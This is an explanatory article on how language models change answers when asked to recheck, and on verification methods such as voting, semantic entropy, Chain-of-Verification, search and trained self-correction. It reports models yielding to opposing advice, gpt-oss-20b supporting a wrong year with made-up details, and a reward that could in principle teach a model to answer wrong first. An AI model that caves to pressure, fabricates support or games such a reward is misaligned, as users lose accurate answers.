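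Gemma changed 33% of its answers when its first answer was hidden and 13% when it was shown. When the first answer was shown and no advice was given, Gemma never changed it, and its confidence rose well above what the evidence justified. To check that Gemma wasn't simply copying the answer shown, the researchers replaced its first answer with a wrong one on an easy task. Gemma changed the wrong answer about three quarters of the time.

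Opposing advice had the reverse effect. Gemma switched 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues compared its confidence with the result of Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine a prior probability with new evidence. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should become:

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

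The model should therefore keep its answer, but with less confidence. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would allow. In this example, a shift that large would lower the model's confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence only slightly more than Bayes' rule would allow.

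Gemma even followed advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy on two-choice questions, which is no better than a coin toss. When Gemma's first answer was hidden and such an adviser disagreed with it, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

These findings could explain both kinds of failure. A neutral request leaves the model's own answer in view, and the model tends to keep it. "Are you sure?" may work more like opposing advice, since people often ask that when they doubt an answer. Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in GPT-4o too, but most of their detailed results come from one small model and one type of question.

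### What the user learns from a second answer

If a model changes its answer when asked to recheck it, that is mainly a reason to doubt both versions. The model in the first example corrects three of its 20 wrong answers and makes four of its 80 right answers wrong. Suppose it also replaces three wrong answers with different wrong ones. Of the ten answers it changes, the first version was right in four cases and the second in three.

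| On review | Answers | First answer right | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model changes its answer | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Model keeps its answer | 90 | 76 | 76 |

When this model changes its answer, the first answer is right 40% of the time, the second is right 30% of the time, and neither is right the other 30%. When it keeps its answer, the chance that the answer is right rises only from 80% to 84%.

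The first answer was also more likely to be right than its replacement in some real tests. Pawitan and Holmes found that when Mistral changed its answer, the new one was right only 36% of the time on one set of questions and 32% on the other. Each question had two options, so the first answer had been right 64% and 68% of the time in those cases. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4 got 88% right at first, then changed 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The answers it changed had therefore been right about 72% of the time, compared with about 91% for those it kept.

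Most of the changes Gemini 3 Pro made after "Are you sure?" were corrections, as were most of the changes on logical formulas. A user who doesn't know how the model behaves can't tell from the change alone which answer to prefer, so they need to check the fact elsewhere.

When a model keeps its answer after being asked to recheck it, how reassuring that is depends on how readily the model changes its answers. On a broad test of knowledge, DeepSeek-7B changed 1.3% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 1.3% of its wrong ones, so keeping an answer was almost no evidence that it was right. Repeating the request until the model changes its answer doesn't help, because persistent pressure can also make it abandon right answers.

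A user can at least avoid steering the model. "Please check this" steers it less than "I don't think so", and it is safer not to name a suspected answer, since the model may agree just because the user named it. Pasting the answer into a new chat and asking whether it is correct, without saying where it came from, may make the model less biased toward it. If the model does change its answer, the user can check whether the reasoning it gives supports the new one. Reasoning that still supports the old answer suggests that the model switched without finding a mistake.

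## Checking an answer with fresh samples, sources or tools

A plain recheck gives a model only the question and its own answer to work with. Asking the question again in separate conversations adds other answers the model might have given. A search engine or a code test adds information from outside the model. These checks take more work than a plain recheck, and each misses some kinds of error.

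### Voting among repeated answers

The simplest method is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer, which researchers call majority voting or self-consistency. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues tried it on school math problems with PaLM, a Google model. Accuracy rose from 56.5% with a single answer to 74.4% with the most common of 40 answers.

Suppose a user asks a model ten times when a bridge opened. Six replies give 1931, three give 1932 and one gives 1913. The most common answer is 1931, and its 60% share is a rough measure of confidence. But if all ten replies give 1931 and the bridge opened in 1932, the most common answer is wrong despite its 100% share.

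Voting therefore works best when wrong answers differ from one another. The figures in *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) fit a pool of 20 answers, eight of them right, from which a program draws nine at random and takes a vote. A single answer drawn at random from this pool is right 40% of the time. The vote is right 97.8% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are all different, but only 20.5% of the time if they are all the same.

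*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made small models less accurate on most of the hard science problems in its test. It also reports that neither agreement among the answers nor the spread of the token probabilities could be used to tell from a few samples which problems were worth voting on.

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, calculated how much computation a perfect rule for choosing when to vote could save. In all 12 of their tests on small models, the rule would have used less than a third of the computation needed to always take a vote of five, and produced 9% to 74% more right answers. These figures are an upper limit, because applying the rule would require knowing in advance whether a vote would help.

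On factual questions, voting mostly replaces wrong answers with abstentions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) compared single answers with votes among up to 15 answers for five models. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash became steadily more accurate, gaining just 4 points on SimpleQA. But the share of wrong answers fell for every model, by about 5 points for o3-mini and 8 for GPT-5-mini. Of the GPT-5-mini errors that voting removed on SimpleQA, 74% became abstentions and 26% became right answers. "I don't know" can also win a vote, so a guess that appears in only a few runs may lose to it.

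### Measuring disagreement in meaning

A simple vote counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoided this by grouping answers by meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question and used another language model to judge whether one answer implied another. Two answers went into the same group if each implied the other. The last step was to measure how widely the answers spread across the groups:

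semantic entropy = −sum over groups of (share of answers in group) × ln(share of answers in group)

For the bridge, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. Ten different answers would give the maximum of 2.30. A developer could have the system search for the date, or decline to answer, whenever the entropy is above 0.5. That rule would flag the bridge question, but it would miss a question for which all ten replies give the same wrong year, because the entropy would be zero.

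Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a similar measure that ignored meaning. Farquhar and colleagues also adapted it to biographies written by GPT-4. They split each biography into individual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared the claim with three new answers to each question. They say the method detects errors that vary arbitrarily between runs but doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

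Consistent errors were a serious problem in a more recent test. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy with four models on seven sets of questions and tasks. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62 and was close to 0.5, or chance, on four of the seven sets. Depending on the set, 39% to 99% of hallucinations came with samples that all fell into one group.

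How the researchers grouped the answers may explain part of this. Farquhar and colleagues checked whether answers implied each other, while Pawar and colleagues compared numerical representations of the texts, which can be almost identical for two sentences that differ only in a name or an amount. The 99% figure comes from summaries of financial texts with easily confused names. On those summaries, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 for GPT-5.4, while a related measure that used the same similarities without grouping the answers had an AUROC of 0.75. The samples therefore probably differed in ways that the grouping hid.

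For GPT-5.4, a score based on token probabilities, combined across the ten samples, did better than standard semantic entropy on all seven sets. It can still miss an error that the model gives a high probability every time.

The share of consistent errors varies widely between models and tasks. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of general-knowledge questions. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more, so that disagreement between answers reveals more of their errors.

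### Asking about each claim without showing the draft

Chain-of-Verification checks the claims in an answer one at a time. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, described four steps:

1. The model writes a draft answer.
2. It writes questions that test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft to fit the new answers.

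In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago, so the final list left her out.

The method works better if the model can't see the draft during the third step. Models tend to support what they have already written, so if the draft says that Clinton was born in New York, the model is more likely to repeat the claim. Without the draft, the model has to recall her birthplace again, and a question about one person is easier than a request for a whole list. Only about 17% of the names in the model's draft lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names correctly.

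The table shows results for Llama 65B, a model from 2023, on lists of people by profession and birthplace and on short biographies.

| Method | Names that were right | Biography facts that were right | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 56% | 16.6 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 29% | 61% | 12.8 |
| Each question answered separately, draft hidden | 32% | 64% | 11.7 |
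| Draft hidden, then compared with the answers in an extra step | not tested | 71% | 12.3 |

A draft biography had roughly nine true facts and seven false ones. The best method left about nine true facts and between three and four false ones. On the lists, the version that worked best cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38.

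The wording of the questions also mattered. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the final names were right when the model asked itself open questions, and 19% when it asked yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true, so "Where was she born?" is a better check than "Was she born in New York?"

The most thorough version of this method runs the model once for each question and again for each comparison with the draft, so the computation grows with the number of claims. The method also relies on the model's memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data it may confirm wrong answers, especially in fields such as engineering that depend on detailed and changing information.

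More recently, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (*Do I Really Know?*, 2026) built a similar check into training. They trained small models to answer a question, ask and answer a related question, answer the original again, and abstain if the two answers conflicted. They left the false answers in the training examples out of the training target so that the models wouldn't learn them. The table compares this method with abstaining whenever sampled answers disagree. Each cell gives the share of trivia questions answered right, then the share answered wrong.

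| Model | Ordinary answers | Abstains if samples disagree | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0% / 22.0% | 74.0% / 11.3% | 74.3% / 9.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9% / 14.8% | 58.4% / 2.1% | 75.0% / 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.5% / 40.5% | 14.8% / 1.7% | 50.0% / 13.7% |

For Llama and Qwen, the sampling check removed more errors than the trained check, but also many more right answers. The two methods are hard to compare for these models because a looser rule for disagreement would have kept more errors and more right answers. Gemma answered about the same number of questions with either method, and the trained check was only slightly better.

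### Search, tests and second models

Zhao and colleagues prove that no way of running a model and combining its replies, including sampling and self-questioning, can add information about the right answer that the model lacks. For a birthday the model has never seen, their formula gives an error rate of at least 88%, a looser limit than the 99.7% calculated earlier. More computation can help if the model knows the fact but has failed to use it, but otherwise the information has to come from outside the model.

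In a test of GPT-5-mini on 200 questions about hard-to-find facts, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0% when the model could search. Without search, almost 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

Even with search, 8% of the answers were wrong. The test used a fixed, curated collection of documents, so it shows little about how well models handle bad sources on the open web. Pages can be outdated or misread, and several may have copied the same mistake, in which case they amount to only one piece of evidence.

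Running a program gives more definite feedback, but only for the inputs tested. Suppose a function should return the absolute value of a number but returns the number unchanged. It passes tests on 3 and 7 and fails only on negative numbers. If the same model writes the function and the tests, one misunderstanding of the task can affect both.

Proof checkers such as Lean are stricter, because they accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The main risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its reader thinks. In Lean's standard mathematical library, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a theorem about division can differ from the textbook version. Most everyday factual claims can't be checked this way.

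Checking an answer with a second model helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-choice questions right. If their errors are independent and each wrong option is equally likely, an answer they agree on is right about 98% of the time. If they always make the same errors, such an answer is right only 80% of the time. Real models fall between these two cases, and the trivia results described earlier suggest that their errors often overlap.

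Access to sources can matter more than using a different model. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a search tool and had it check facts from its own earlier reasoning, asking about each one separately. The model could decline to judge a fact, and people who reviewed a small sample of the verdicts it gave found almost all of them correct.

### Training a model to correct itself

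Developers can also train a model so that a plain recheck works better. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) described an early success, SCoRe, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate successful corrections. Depending on the examples, the model either kept changing right answers to wrong ones or learned to make almost no changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning also taught it not to change its answers, because it could earn full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

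SCoRe trains the model in two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can then improve its reward only by making better second answers. In the second stage both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

Suppose α is 2 and a right answer scores 1. A model that corrects a wrong answer earns 3 points in total, one that keeps a right answer earns 2, and one that changes a right answer to a wrong one loses 1. This could in principle train a model to give a wrong answer first and then correct it, but first-answer accuracy rose during the training.

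The table shows results on 500 competition math problems, with the last two columns derived from the published figures.

| Gemini 1.5 Flash | First answer right | Right after recheck | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |

Rechecking improved mostly because the model left correct answers alone. A version trained only to give one good answer got 61.8% right. SCoRe's second answers were 2.6 points more accurate but took about twice the computation. Voting among 32 solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting among 16 solutions, each corrected once, raised it by 10.5.

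Kumar and colleagues tested the method only on math and programming, where a program can score answers during training. Developers often train reasoning models with similar rewards, and these models now check their work in writing before they reply.

### Checks inside a reasoning model's answer

In math, a model that rechecks its answer while reasoning usually confirms it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined the reasoning of eight models on five sets of problems, using another language model to find each point where a possible final answer appeared. More than 90% of the checks after the first such answer left it unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. These checks took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

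The study doesn't count mistakes that a model corrects before it reaches its first answer, so it understates the value of checking as a whole. Examples with many checks also helped in training. Two small models scored about 4 points higher when trained on solutions with six possible answers than when trained on solutions with one. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers.

Some reasoning before the answer often helps with factual questions. Zhao and colleagues compared models set to low or moderate reasoning with models using little or no reasoning. The table shows their results on SimpleQA.

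| Model | Right, little or no reasoning | Right, with reasoning | Wrong, little or no reasoning | Wrong, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% | 41% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 22% | 82% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 22% | 29% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 26% | 38% | 46% |

All four models got more questions right, but Gemini and Claude also got more wrong because they declined fewer questions.

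Gekhman and colleagues investigated why reasoning helps a model recall a simple fact. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, close to the 27.9% it reached with its real reasoning. The extra computation therefore helps even when the text has no useful content. Recalling related facts also helps. For example, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but the right one after listing the kings in order.

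Recalling a fact wrongly can lead the model to a wrong answer. Final answers were right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Harder questions could explain part of that gap, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts that mentioned facts and had all of them confirmed by search would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. Keeping every attempt that mentioned facts, whether or not search confirmed them, would have raised it to 30.2%, which is most of the same gain.

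Longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce a model's factual errors. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of 14 models, it increased wrong answers on SimpleQA by 9 points for GPT-5, more than 15 for GPT-5-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less. Where longer reasoning did reduce errors, as with Grok-3 mini, most of the errors it removed became abstentions rather than right answers.

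In one example, gpt-oss-20b was asked what year a researcher received an award. It declined to answer with little reasoning, but with more it went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure", supported the guess with made-up details, and gave the wrong year. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle such doubts better.

### Choosing a check for the question

The best check depends mainly on whether the model is likely to have the information it needs and whether a program or source can test the result.

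| Kind of question | Suitable check | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation or logic puzzle | A reasoning model, then a vote among several answers | A mistake that most of the answers share |
| Computer program | Running tests, including unusual inputs | Cases the tests leave out |
| Mathematical theorem | A proof checker | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Well-known fact | An open question in a new chat, without the first answer | A common misconception |
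| Rare or recent fact | Search, then reading the source | An outdated, copied or misread page |
| Long text with many facts | A separate search for each important claim | Claims that nobody checked |

Repeating a question in new chats is an easy first check. If a model gives the three bridge dates with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, at least two of three fresh answers will differ about 76% of the time. Disagreement is a good reason to look the fact up, which is still worth doing when the answers agree if an error would have serious consequences.

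*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends combining several safeguards in medicine, including semantic entropy, answers drawn from approved sources, and verification questions. The order in which a clinic uses them affects which errors it can catch. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and repeats the same error in every sample for eight of those 20. A clinic that consulted its approved sources only when the samples disagreed would never check those eight. If it consulted them for every question, it could catch the errors that the sources contradict.
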